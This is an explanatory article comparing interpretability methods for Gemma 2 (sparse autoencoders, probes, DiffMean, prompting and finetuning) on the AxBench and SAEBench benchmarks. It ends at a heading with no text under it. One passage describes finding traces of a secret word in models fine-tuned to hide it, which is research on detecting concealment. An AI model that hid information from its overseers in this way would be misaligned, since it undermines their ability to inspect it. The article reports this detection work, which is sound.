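# Interpretability benchmarks built on Gemma 2 and the method rankings they produced

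## Gemma 2, sparse autoencoders and the two benchmarks

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a language model computes between receiving a text and producing a reply. They look for the parts of those numbers that represent concepts, which are things people can name, such as a profession or the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024 researchers had many methods for finding concepts but little agreement on how to compare them. Two benchmarks from 2025, AxBench and SAEBench, became standard tests. Both took most of their results from Gemma 2, a family of small open language models from Google DeepMind.

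*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares different kinds of method: prompting, finetuning, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn without labels, and a group of techniques that need little compute and mostly learn from labelled examples. It found that prompting outperforms SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE designs with one another and with a few simpler baselines. It doesn't test prompting or finetuning, so its rankings can help someone choose an SAE but seldom show whether another kind of method would work better.

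### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind Gemma 2 and nearly every other current language model, each vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector and those of earlier tokens as input, and adds its result to the vector. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. The course notes of Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, credit Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing the idea.

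Early layers pass information to later ones only through this total, so it is the natural place to read a model or intervene on it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) calls it a bottleneck. A large error in copying the residual stream affects all later processing, while a large error in copying one layer's output does limited damage because a single layer usually contributes only a small fraction of the sum. AxBench and SAEBench both work on the residual stream.

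*Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a 2B model with 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 dimensions, a 9B model with 42 layers and 3,584 dimensions, and a 27B model with 46 layers and 4,608 dimensions. A passage of 128 tokens therefore yields nearly 295,000 numbers at a single layer of the smallest model. That model has about 2.6 billion parameters, despite its "2B" label, and some 590 million of them are in the table that converts tokens to vectors. Papers in this literature count layers from zero, so "layer 12" of Gemma-2-2B is the thirteenth of 26, about halfway up.

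### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Researchers once hoped for something like one concept per neuron, which would have been the easiest arrangement to study. But individual neurons turned out to be active for many unrelated things, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the public announcement of the SAE release. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual hypothesis about the cause, superposition, in which the model encodes more features than the layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to each other but vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles, and the overlaps cause little confusion as long as few directions are in use at once. This seems plausible for language. In Google DeepMind's example, the concept of relativity is useful for a text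 about Einstein and the concept of eggs for a text about omelettes, but relativity is hardly useful for the omelette text.

An SAE is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes an activation vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, converts it into a much longer list $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers that are almost all zero, and rebuilds the original from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

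$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction, and multiplying it by $x$ measures how far the activation points that way. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is also a direction, and the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the few columns with nonzero weights, plus a constant. A latent is one unit of the list, together with its encoder and decoder directions. Many papers call this a "feature", but Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" because it distinguishes what the SAE learned from whatever features the language model really uses, which nobody can observe directly.

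If superposition is right, the number of latents $M$ has to be much larger than $n$, or the SAE would have fewer directions than the model uses. The narrowest SAEs in Google DeepMind's release have 16,384 latents, about seven per dimension of Gemma-2-2B. The widest have 1,048,576, about 455 per dimension.

Extra latents create a problem of their own. With seven latents per dimension and no further constraint, an SAE could copy its input perfectly and reveal nothing about it. So training minimises two quantities together. In the original design, which Karvonen and colleagues write out, the loss is

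$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of all the activations, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error the training will accept in exchange for sparsity.

This penalty has a side effect. It grows with the *strength* of each active latent as well as with the number of active latents, so it pushes down activations that ought to be strong. The Gemma Scope SAEs avoid this by penalising the count alone:

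$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0$$

Here $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of nonzero latents. Papers report its average over tokens as L0, and a low L0 means high sparsity. These SAEs pair the count penalty with the JumpReLU activation function, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. With a threshold of 2, an input of 1.9 gives 0 and an input of 2.1 gives 2.1. The count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so Lieberum and colleagues train the thresholds with an approximate one.

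Neither loss measures whether the latents are meaningful. Researchers hope that an SAE trained to rebuild activations from a few parts will find the parts the model itself uses, but a low loss does not establish that it has. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of infinite width with one active latent per token could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still offer no insight into the model. Researchers also have no list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so they need outside benchmarks to evaluate it.

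### Probes and steering vectors

The older alternatives start from a concept someone has already chosen. A linear probe is a classifier that learns a direction $w$ from labelled examples, so that $h \cdot w$ is high when the activation $h$ comes from a text with the concept and low otherwise. A steering vector is a direction added to the residual stream while the model generates text, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha w$ to push the output towards a concept, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Difference-in-means, or DiffMean, is the simplest way to compute such a direction. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

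An SAE latent can also both detect a concept and steer the model, and AxBench depends on this. Wu and colleagues detect with the latent's encoder direction and steer with its decoder direction, so they can score it on the same scale as a probe or a difference of means.

The methods don't start from the same information. In AxBench, the supervised methods receive 144 training examples per concept, half of them positive, all written by language models. For the benchmark's own method, ReFT-r1, this costs about $0.008 per concept. In the standard setting, an SAE receives no examples of the concept, only a text label attached to one of its latents. But it supplies thousands of directions without anyone having to think of the concepts first. Supervised methods can't do this, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, and it is the main reason to use an SAE even where a probe scores higher.

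### Why Gemma 2 became the test model

SAEs take much more compute to train than probes, so SAE research tends to concentrate on models that already have them. Before mid-2024, most SAE work on larger models used the residual stream at a single layer, often in proprietary models that outsiders could not inspect. Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. The number of SAEs exceeds 2,000 if versions at different sparsities are counted separately. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. They estimated that the work used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3, and they stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk. Few academic groups could have repeated this for another model. Google DeepMind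 said it wanted to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research.

The SAEs came without names for their latents, which were identified only by number. With millions of latents, another language model has to work out what activates each one. Karvonen and colleagues describe the usual procedure. A language model receives texts that activate the latent, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and writes a short description. To test the description, a language model then receives a shuffled set of new texts and predicts from the description alone which of them will activate the latent.

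Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the internals of language models, hosts descriptions of this kind for Gemma Scope. A typical entry, for latent 11515 of a 16,384-latent SAE at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, lists three automatic labels, each from a different language model: "references to labels and labeling in content", "label", and "label and labels". The first describes a subject and the other two describe a word. For the same latent, a benchmark that used the first label as its concept would set a broader task than one that used the second. At least one latent, in the million-wide SAE at layer 12, has no explanation on its Neuronpedia page.

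AxBench needed both the SAEs and the labels. Wu and colleagues say they preferred models with ready-trained SAEs to save training cost. They drew their concepts from Neuronpedia's lists, whose labels came mostly from gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4o-mini, two inexpensive OpenAI models. Gemma Scope includes SAEs for three layers of the 27B model, but no public concept list accompanied them, so AxBench left that model out and used models of at most 9 billion parameters.

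The availability of SAEs also affected AxBench's design. AxBench scores answers to instructions, so it tests instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow requests. Gemma Scope has SAEs for the instruction-tuned 9B model only at layers 9, 20 and 31, and AxBench uses layers 20 and 31. There were no SAEs for the instruction-tuned 2B model, so Wu and colleagues used SAEs from the base model, the version without that further training. They describe this as common practice, but it means that half of AxBench's SAE results come from SAEs applied to a slightly different model from the one they were trained on.

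SAEBench relied less on the Gemma Scope release. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs themselves, using the same data in the same order, so that differences in score would reflect the SAEs' designs rather than their training data. They trained each one on 500 million tokens, a small fraction of the number used for Gemma Scope's SAEs. They also used the same designs on Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model, but made Gemma-2-2B the main subject because several of their tests assume that the model robustly represents things like spelling and professions, which they thought less likely in the smaller model. They scored Gemma Scope's SAEs for the 2B and 9B models as well.

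None of these reasons has to do with Gemma 2 being typical. The 2B and 9B models are slightly unusual because the Gemma Team trained them by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each next token. The team trained the 27B model on text in the ordinary way. Even so, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b* page lists three further releases of tools for the model during 2025, including a set of Matryoshka SAEs. Google DeepMind released a successor suite, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), only in December of that year, extending the approach to the whole Gemma 3 family.

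### How the two benchmarks divide the work

| | AxBench | SAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| What it ranks | Kinds of method, SAEs among them | Seven designs of SAE |
| Main models | Instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Gemma-2-2B, with Pythia-160M beside it |
| Layers | 10 and 20 (2B); 20 and 31 (9B) | 12 (Gemma-2-2B); 8 (Pythia-160M) |
| SAEs | Gemma Scope | Over 200 of its own, plus Gemma Scope |
| Source of concepts | 500 Neuronpedia labels for each layer tested | Existing labelled datasets, for the tests that need concepts |
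| Tasks | Concept detection and steering | Eight measures of SAE quality |
| Compared with SAEs | Prompting, finetuning, probes, DiffMean and others | A few baselines, such as principal components and single residual-stream channels |

On AxBench, SAEs were uncompetitive at both concept detection and steering, and prompting was the best way to steer. On SAEBench, the Matryoshka design, which trains each of several nested subsets of latents to reconstruct the activation by itself, was the best at separating concepts, though its reconstructions were slightly worse. These results are consistent, since a design can outperform other SAEs and still do worse than a probe.

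The two teams also had different ties to the tools. The SAEBench team includes Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, who worked on Gemma Scope, and three people whom Google DeepMind thanked for Neuronpedia's demonstration of it. AxBench came mainly from Stanford, and its lead author had earlier developed the finetuning method on which ReFT-r1 builds, so the team was testing a method of its own. These ties don't discredit the scores, and both teams released their data or code. SAEBench also reports results unfavorable to SAEs. Baseline methods beat them on several of its eight measures, which the team kept in the suite for coverage.

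## Concept detection: how AxBench measures it and which methods win

Concept detection is the simpler of AxBench's two tasks. A method uses a model's activations on a text to compute a number that should be high if the text expresses the concept and low if it doesn't. Wu and colleagues found that supervised methods such as difference-in-means do this best. SAEs average 0.695, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the same SAEs score 0.917 when labelled texts are used to choose the latent, so most of the shortfall comes from which latent AxBench uses for each concept.

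### The texts for one concept

AxBench's concepts are automatically generated labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each concept comes with a latent. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) gives three examples: "references to debugging processes and tools", "biographical information about a person" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

Nobody has labelled collections of text for concepts this specific, so Wu and colleagues had language models write them. GPT-4o-mini did most of the writing. For the concept of mathematical roots, the process goes like this:

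1. GPT-4o-mini receives an ordinary instruction of a suitable kind, here a mathematical one, and writes a response that works in the concept. These responses are the positive texts.
2. Gemma 2 itself responds to other instructions, without any mention of the concept. These responses are the ordinary negatives.
3. For the test set only, GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, keeps those with more than one meaning, and writes responses that use such a word in another sense. These are the hard negatives. For this concept, one might describe the roots of a tree or the Latin root of a word.

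Besides its 144 training texts, each concept has about 72 test texts, half of them positive. The hard negatives test whether a detector responds to a word regardless of its meaning. A detector that responds to "root" in any sense will score the text about the tree as highly as one about a quadratic equation. The supervised methods are trained without hard negatives, so they can't learn from examples to avoid this mistake.

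### From token scores to a text score

Gemma 2 produces an activation $h_i$ at each token $i$ of the text, and a detector has to turn it into a token score $s_i$. DiffMean does this with the difference between $\bar{h}^{+}$ and $\bar{h}^{-}$, the mean activations on the positive and negative training texts:

$$w = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}, \qquad s_i = h_i \cdot w$$

The linear probe computes its score in the same way, $s_i = h_i \cdot w$, but finds $w$ by gradual adjustment. Training converts each score into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-h \cdot w})$ and changes $w$ to reduce the loss

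$$-\,y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. A probe can therefore give little weight to a dimension that varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. DiffMean can't do this because it uses only the averages.

ReFT-r1 also learns one direction per concept, but keeps only positive scores:

$$s_i = \max(0,\; h_i \cdot w)$$

Its training has a second aim, since the same $w$ must also push the model towards the concept when added to the activations.

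For an SAE, the score is the activation of one latent:

$$s_i = \sigma(h_i \cdot w_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})$$

This is the encoder equation for a single latent, with JumpReLU as $\sigma$. AxBench trains nothing in this case.

Each text needs a single score, so the scores of its tokens must be combined. The AxBench paper describes this step inconsistently, giving the maximum over tokens in one place and the mean in another. Rumbelow took the maximum when testing a new method with AxBench's evaluation procedure. The choice can change which of two texts ranks higher. If one text has token scores of 0, 0, 9, 0 and 1, and another has 3 at all five tokens, the first has the higher maximum (9 to 3) but the lower mean (2 to 3). The maximum suits a concept that a single word can reveal, while the mean suits one spread through the whole text, such as a formal tone.

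*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) provides some evidence on how much this matters. It compares 19 ways of combining a passage's token activations on Gemma-2-9B and two other models. The best rule averaged 0.780 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, compared with 0.764 for the popular choice of using only the last token. Changing how the concept's direction was computed made a much larger difference, about 0.15. The comparison with AxBench is loose because *PoolBench* combines activations before scoring them, which is equivalent to combining scores only when the rule is a mean and the detector is linear. Still, a difference of 0.016 would be enough to reorder AxBench's top three methods, which are 0.004 apart, though it is far too small to explain the plain SAE's deficit of almost 0.25. Changing the rule also can't help with texts on which a latent never fires, since the maximum and mean of its activations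 are both zero.

### What an AUROC score means

AxBench reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives a detector catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging a text moves from strict to lax. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of probing on natural datasets, uses the same measure. The area has a simpler interpretation, which Agarwal writes as a probability:

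$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big)$$

AUROC is the chance that a random positive text $x^{+}$ scores higher than a random negative text $x^{-}$, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose three positive texts score 5, 4 and 1, and three negative texts score 2, 0.5 and 0. The positive text scores higher in eight of the nine possible positive-negative pairs, all except the pair with scores 1 and 2, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Doubling every score would not change the AUROC, so AxBench can compare detectors whose scores have different scales.

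An AxBench concept with 36 positives and 36 negatives has 1,296 positive-negative pairs. A detector that scores 0.942 gets about 75 of them wrong, and one that scores 0.695 gets about 395 wrong.

Ties matter more for SAEs than for the other methods. DiffMean and the probe almost never give two texts exactly the same score, but an SAE latent is zero on most tokens and can easily be zero on a whole text. Take a latent that never fires on a negative text and fires on a share $p$ of the positive ones. The positives on which it fires win every comparison and the rest tie every comparison, so

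$$\text{AUROC} = p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+p)$$

Such a latent never raises a false alarm, yet if it fires on only half of the positive texts it scores just 0.75.

### The ranking

The first column of numbers below is the average over the four layers that AxBench tests, two in each model. The second is AxBench's result for only layer 20 of the instruction-tuned 2B model, which Rumbelow used for comparison.

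| Method | Average AUROC | 2B, layer 20 | Use of the labelled texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.946 | Computes a direction |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | Trains a direction |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.965 | Trains a direction |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.921 | None; uses the concept's description |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.911 | Chooses a latent |
| Bag-of-words | 0.914 | 0.931 | Trains a classifier on word counts |
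| SAE | 0.695 | 0.755 | None; uses the latent that came with the label |

Wu and colleagues write in their summary for general readers that "simple statistical checks inside the model outperform everything else". That is true on average, but the margin is small. DiffMean beats prompting by 0.013, or about 17 pairs out of 1,296. Its lead over the probe and ReFT-r1 is even smaller, and at layer 20 of the 2B model it trails ReFT-r1 by 0.019. The ranking is best read as a group of six methods scoring between 0.91 and 0.95, with the plain SAE far below them. It doesn't carry over to steering, where the probe comes last on AxBench's leaderboard.

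Two weaker methods help to explain the gap. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which activations vary most, and linear artificial tomography (LAT) takes a similar direction from differences between pairs of activations. At layer 20 of the 2B model, PCA scored 0.712 and LAT 0.809. Rumbelow notes that both learn from positive texts only. Every method that learned from both positives and negatives scored above 0.91 there, while PCA and LAT did about as badly as the plain SAE, which used neither. Negative examples therefore seem to help a lot on this test. Prompting is the exception, scoring 0.921 without any labelled texts.

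### Choosing the latent with labelled texts

SAE-A uses the same SAEs and test texts as the plain SAE method, but selects the latent by its AUROC on the 144 training texts rather than by its automatic label. It calculates an AUROC for every latent in the SAE, about 16,000 of them, and uses the best one to score the test texts. With so many candidates and so few texts, some latents will do well on the training set by luck, but that luck doesn't carry over to new texts, so the test score is fair.

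This change raises the average from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes 90% of the gap with DiffMean. No choice of latent could have done this if the SAEs had learned nothing related to the concepts. The 0.695 therefore largely reflects how well the automatic labels identify latents that can detect what the labels describe.

A label can fail at this in two ways. It can be wrong or too vague, which is plausible because inexpensive models wrote most of the labels. It can also be accurate but incomplete, because it is based only on texts where the latent fires, not on texts where it doesn't. For example, a latent that fires only on square roots might receive a label about mathematical roots in general. GPT-4o-mini would then write test texts about the roots of polynomials, and the latent would not fire on them.

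The average AUROC doesn't show which failure is more common. If the attached latent is perfect for 39% of concepts and no better than chance for the other 61%, the average is 0.695. If every latent instead fires on 39% of its concept's positive texts and on none of the negatives, the formula above also gives an average of 0.695. Better labelling would fix the first case, because the bad labels are attached to the wrong latents. In the second case, it would make the labels narrower and more accurate, but the person looking for mathematical roots would still need at least one more latent.

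There is also a reason not to take SAE-A's 0.917 as proof that the SAEs contain good latents for these concepts. Rumbelow applied the same selection procedure to a much cruder dictionary, built with Rumbelow's own method, Exemplar Partitioning, which groups whole activations instead of breaking them into parts. It assigns each activation in a stream to the region of the nearest stored example, or makes it the first example of a new region if none is close enough. A text's score for a region is the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the region's average. As with SAE-A, the dictionary is built without labels, which are used only to choose one region per concept.

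With 5,796 regions, this method scored 0.937 at layer 20 of the 2B model, against 0.911 for SAE-A. This comparison slightly favors the new method, since 0.937 is the best of ten configurations on the test texts. The same regions scored only 0.832 when each was represented by its first example instead of the average. The coarsest dictionary had just 226 regions, far too few to give each of 500 concepts its own, yet it still scored 0.889. The plain SAE, with 16,384 latents, scored 0.755. So with 144 labelled texts, almost any reasonable dictionary can score highly, and much of SAE-A's result comes from the labels and the ease of the test.

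Someone who searches Neuronpedia for a concept and trusts the first matching SAE label should expect a score of about 0.695. With labelled texts, they can expect about 0.917 from an SAE, but they can also use those texts to get 0.942 without one, by subtracting the model's average activation on texts that lack the concept from its average on texts that contain it.

### How much the words give away

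The bag-of-words classifier counts the words in each text and learns from the training set which ones go with the concept, without using Gemma 2's activations. It still scores 0.914 on average, and its 0.931 at layer 20 of the 2B model beats both prompting and SAE-A. Its average margin over the chance level of 0.5 is 94% of the margin for DiffMean, which does use the activations.

This is less surprising given how AxBench produces its texts. A model that has to work mathematical roots into a response will probably write "equation", "polynomial" and "square". The hard negatives should defeat a search for one word, but their other words also differ. A text about tree roots is likely to contain "soil" and "trunk", so a classifier that counts all the words can often separate the two senses without representing either.

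Some methods may also benefit from differences in authorship. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive training texts and Gemma 2 wrote all the negative ones, so the two sets differ in style as well as content. Any method that learns from these texts, including the probe, DiffMean and SAE-A, could pick up some of that difference, but the plain SAE couldn't because it doesn't use them. The hard negatives limit the benefit, since GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. If they made up half of the test negatives, a detector that responded only to authorship would score every positive above Gemma's texts and level with the hard negatives, for an AUROC of 0.75. That is well below 0.94 but above the plain SAE's average.

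The strong word-count score weakens the case for the winning methods more than it helps the SAEs. A probe that scores 0.940 may well be reading the model's representation of a concept's meaning, but it could score nearly as high by detecting which words are present, and AxBench can't distinguish the two. The plain SAE still does poorly, scoring 0.219 below word counting, a method that has been available for decades.

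Detection scores are lower on text written by people, though the concepts tested are different. Agarwal tested 17 concepts, such as hedging, academic tone and toxicity, on 37,693 real passages, most of them 300 to 500 tokens long. For seven concepts, the negatives were the positive passages rewritten to remove or replace the relevant expressions, which kept the topic and most of the vocabulary the same. Detection was close to chance for five of those seven (causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and density of negation). Every rule exceeded 0.90 on six concepts, including academic tone and code documentation, and all six had negatives from unrelated sources. These results fit the idea that easy negatives inflate detection scores, but they don't prove it, because the concepts with rewritten negatives also tend to depend on a few small words in a long passage, which may be hard to detect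 against any negatives.

AxBench is also easier than detection in practice because half of its test texts contain the concept, whereas a monitor on a deployed model might look for something that appears in fewer than one text in a hundred. Wu and colleagues include a second version of the test for this situation, with 100 negatives for every positive, or about 3,600 negatives for a concept with 36 positive texts.

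The change would hardly affect AUROC, which compares one positive with one negative at a time and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. But it would affect how many of a detector's flags are correct. On the balanced test, a detector that catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives flags about 32 positives and 2 negatives, so nearly every flag is right. With 3,600 negatives, it flags the same 32 positives but also 180 negatives, so about 85% of its flags are false alarms. A method near the top of AxBench's ranking could therefore still be a poor detector of rare concepts. A sparse latent that fires on few positives but almost never on negatives would look better by this standard than its AUROC suggests.

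### When nobody knows what to look for

One argument for SAEs is that, unlike the supervised methods, they don't need anyone to name a concept first. If a model represents something its developers never suspected, they will have no labelled texts for it and no reason to train a probe.

This is a good argument for the plain SAE, which scored 0.695, but not for SAE-A, which needs the same 144 labelled texts as DiffMean and scores lower with them. Even exploration usually relies on the automatic labels, because nobody can read the activating texts of 16,000 latents, let alone a million. If latents often miss most of what their labels describe, a researcher browsing the labels will get a distorted picture of what the model represents. This is less of a problem when the researcher uses the label only as a starting point, reads the texts behind it and tests the latent on new examples.

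AxBench can't show how valuable this kind of exploration is, because all of its concepts come from SAE labels and it never tests whether a method can find something that wasn't already on a list. That choice of concepts should favour SAEs, since every concept has at least one latent that supposedly matches it. It also means that the supervised methods benefited from SAEs. Wu and colleagues released training data for 16,000 concepts and used it to build ReFT-r1 and DiffMean dictionaries as replacements for an SAE. All of the data cost under $160, so the cost of labels is no longer much of an objection. But the concepts again came from Gemma Scope's labels, so someone had to train an SAE before these dictionaries could be built.

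SAEs aren't the only label-free option either. Rumbelow built the Exemplar Partitioning dictionaries from roughly a thousandth as many tokens as comparable SAEs, and also tested them on a problem closer to real discovery, using 21 models fine-tuned to hide a secret word. In 19 of them, Rumbelow found regions absent from the original model whose associated tokens were related to the secret. Rumbelow already knew the words when inspecting those tokens, which makes a connection easier to see than it would be for someone who didn't.

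## Steering: how AxBench scores it and which methods win

A method that can detect a concept may still be unable to make a model write about it. AxBench's second task tests this by having Gemma 2 answer everyday requests while a method steers the answers towards a concept. Wu and colleagues found that prompting works best, averaging 0.894 on a scale from 0 to 2, while SAEs average 0.165. Newer supervised methods have beaten prompting on some of the same tasks, but the ones that do so on the 9B model are more complex than adding one direction at one layer.

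### From a request to a score

For each concept, AxBench takes ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of requests for testing instruction-tuned models. The instructions are unrelated to the concept, so the model might be asked to explain how to sort a list of numbers while a method steers it towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Each answer can be up to 128 tokens long.

Methods that add a direction $w$ to the activations $h$ also need a steering factor, the $\alpha$ in $h + \alpha w$. If it is too small, the answer doesn't reflect the concept, and if it is too large, the answer becomes repetitive or nonsensical. The best value differs between directions, so AxBench tries 14 factors for each concept, picks the one that scores highest on five of the ten instructions, and reports its score on the other five. This keeps a factor's luck on the first five from inflating the reported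 score. Because AxBench compares factors on only five answers each, it will sometimes miss the best one.

GPT-4o-mini judges every answer. It gives separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for how well the answer expresses the concept ($c$), how relevant it is to the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{r} + \dfrac{1}{f}}$$

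The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. Ratings of 0, 2 and 2 give 0, even though their ordinary average is 1.33. A method therefore can't score well by just repeating "Golden Gate Bridge", or by answering perfectly without mentioning the bridge.

With these ratings, an answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Every nonzero score is between 1 and 2, so the share of answers that score above zero must lie between half the average score and the average itself. That share is between 8% and 17% for SAEs, whose average is 0.165, and between 45% and 89% for prompting. The SAE average is therefore low because a large majority of answers score zero, not because many answers are faintly steered. Some of the minority that work may be very good.

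### How each method steers

Prompting puts an instruction to use the concept before the request and relies on the model to follow it. It does not edit the activations directly.

Three finetuning methods train on 72 example responses that contain the concept, making those responses more probable. Full supervised finetuning (SFT) can change every weight in the model. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two small trained matrices to them. LoReFT also leaves the weights unchanged, but learns a small edit to the residual stream at selected tokens of the prompt. This edit affects the answer because activations at later tokens depend on those at earlier tokens.

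Most of the remaining methods add one direction to the residual stream at every token. DiffMean and the probe reuse their detection directions, and the SAE uses its latent's decoder direction. None of these methods trains its direction on the text the model generates when that direction is added.

ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction, but learns it in the way that finetuning does. Its training starts with the detection score at each token $i$ of an example, $a_i = \max(0,\, h_i \cdot w)$. It takes the $k$ tokens with the highest scores, a set written here as $T$, and uses their average as the strength of the push:

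$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in T} a_j\Big)\, w$$

Training then adjusts $w$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, w\big) + \lambda \sum_{i \notin T} a_i$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the example response, and $P$ is the probability that the steered model gives to it. The first term rewards directions that make a response with the concept more likely. The second reduces the detection scores of all tokens outside the top $k$, so that the detector responds to a few relevant tokens and stays near zero elsewhere. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After training, the strength no longer depends on the text, and ReFT-r1 steers with $h + \alpha w$ like the others.

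The detection part of this objective seems to make little difference to steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained a close copy of ReFT-r1 whose steering strength during training doesn't depend on detecting the concept. At layer 20 it scored 0.504 on the 2B model and 0.633 on the 9B model, compared with 0.509 and 0.630 for ReFT-r1. ReFT-r1 differs from DiffMean by training its direction on the model's output.

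### The ranking

The last column averages all four layers.

| Method | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| SFT | 0.714 | not tested | 0.676 (2B only) |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.157 |
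| LAT | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that prompting outperforms all existing methods, followed by finetuning. That is true of the averages, but most of prompting's lead comes from the 9B model. On the 2B model, LoReFT trails prompting by only 0.009 at layer 20 and leads at layer 10, 0.701 to 0.698. AxBench scores about 2,500 answers per method at each layer, so changing five of them from 0 to 1.5 would produce that 0.003 difference, and noise in the judge's ratings adds further uncertainty.

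Prompting doesn't involve a layer, yet it has two scores on the same 2B model, 0.698 and 0.731. The scores differ because each layer has its own list of concepts, and one list may be easier than another. Comparing scores within a column is therefore safest.

The SAE scores poorly but still beats the probe, PCA and LAT, all of which learn from labelled examples. It also beats the supervised steering vector (SSV), which is missing from the leaderboard and scored only 0.072 at layer 10 of the 2B model and 0.024 at layer 20 of the 9B model. Better ways of choosing the latent raise the SAE's score, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can then outperform simple baselines.

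SSV's near-zero score shows how much the ranking can depend on details of training. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a steering factor fixed at 1 throughout training. A vector of the same kind, also trained to make the example responses more likely, scores 0.663 at layer 10 of the 2B model when training uses a range of factors. It scores 0.736 when training learns the factor along with the direction, which beats prompting's 0.698. On the 9B model, the same two changes raise the score from 0.024 to 0.788 and then 0.821. A low score in AxBench's table therefore applies to a particular implementation and doesn't rule out that kind of method.

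AxBench also reports a win rate, which is the share of concepts on which a method beats the SAE, with a tie counting as half a win. In the results table, the win rate is more than 94% for prompting, 81.8% for ReFT-r1 and 58.7% for DiffMean. The paper's text gives higher figures for ReFT-r1 (88.0%) and DiffMean (61.6%), but the table is the safer source because its averages agree with the values it lists for each layer. In both sets of figures, DiffMean beats the SAE much less consistently than ReFT-r1 does, and the SAE matches or beats DiffMean on a large minority of concepts.

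### Why good detectors can steer badly

The linear probe almost ties with DiffMean at detection, but DiffMean scores more than twice as high on steering.

Suppose a concept raises one number in the activation, $A$, and leaves another, $B$, unchanged, but $A$ and $B$ also rise and fall together for unrelated reasons. The best detector is $A - B$, because the subtraction cancels the shared variation. But steering with this direction raises $A$ and lowers $B$, which the concept never does. DiffMean is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Only $A$ differs between those averages, so steering with DiffMean raises $A$ and leaves $B$ unchanged.

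Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a probe can use any of them that help separate the examples. Its training doesn't favor a direction that changes the output in the right way. DiffMean comes closer by using the average difference in activations between texts with and without the concept, but that difference also reflects anything else that varies between the two sets, such as authorship. ReFT-r1 does much better than both, as expected, since its direction is trained to produce the right responses.

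### Is prompting a fair rival?

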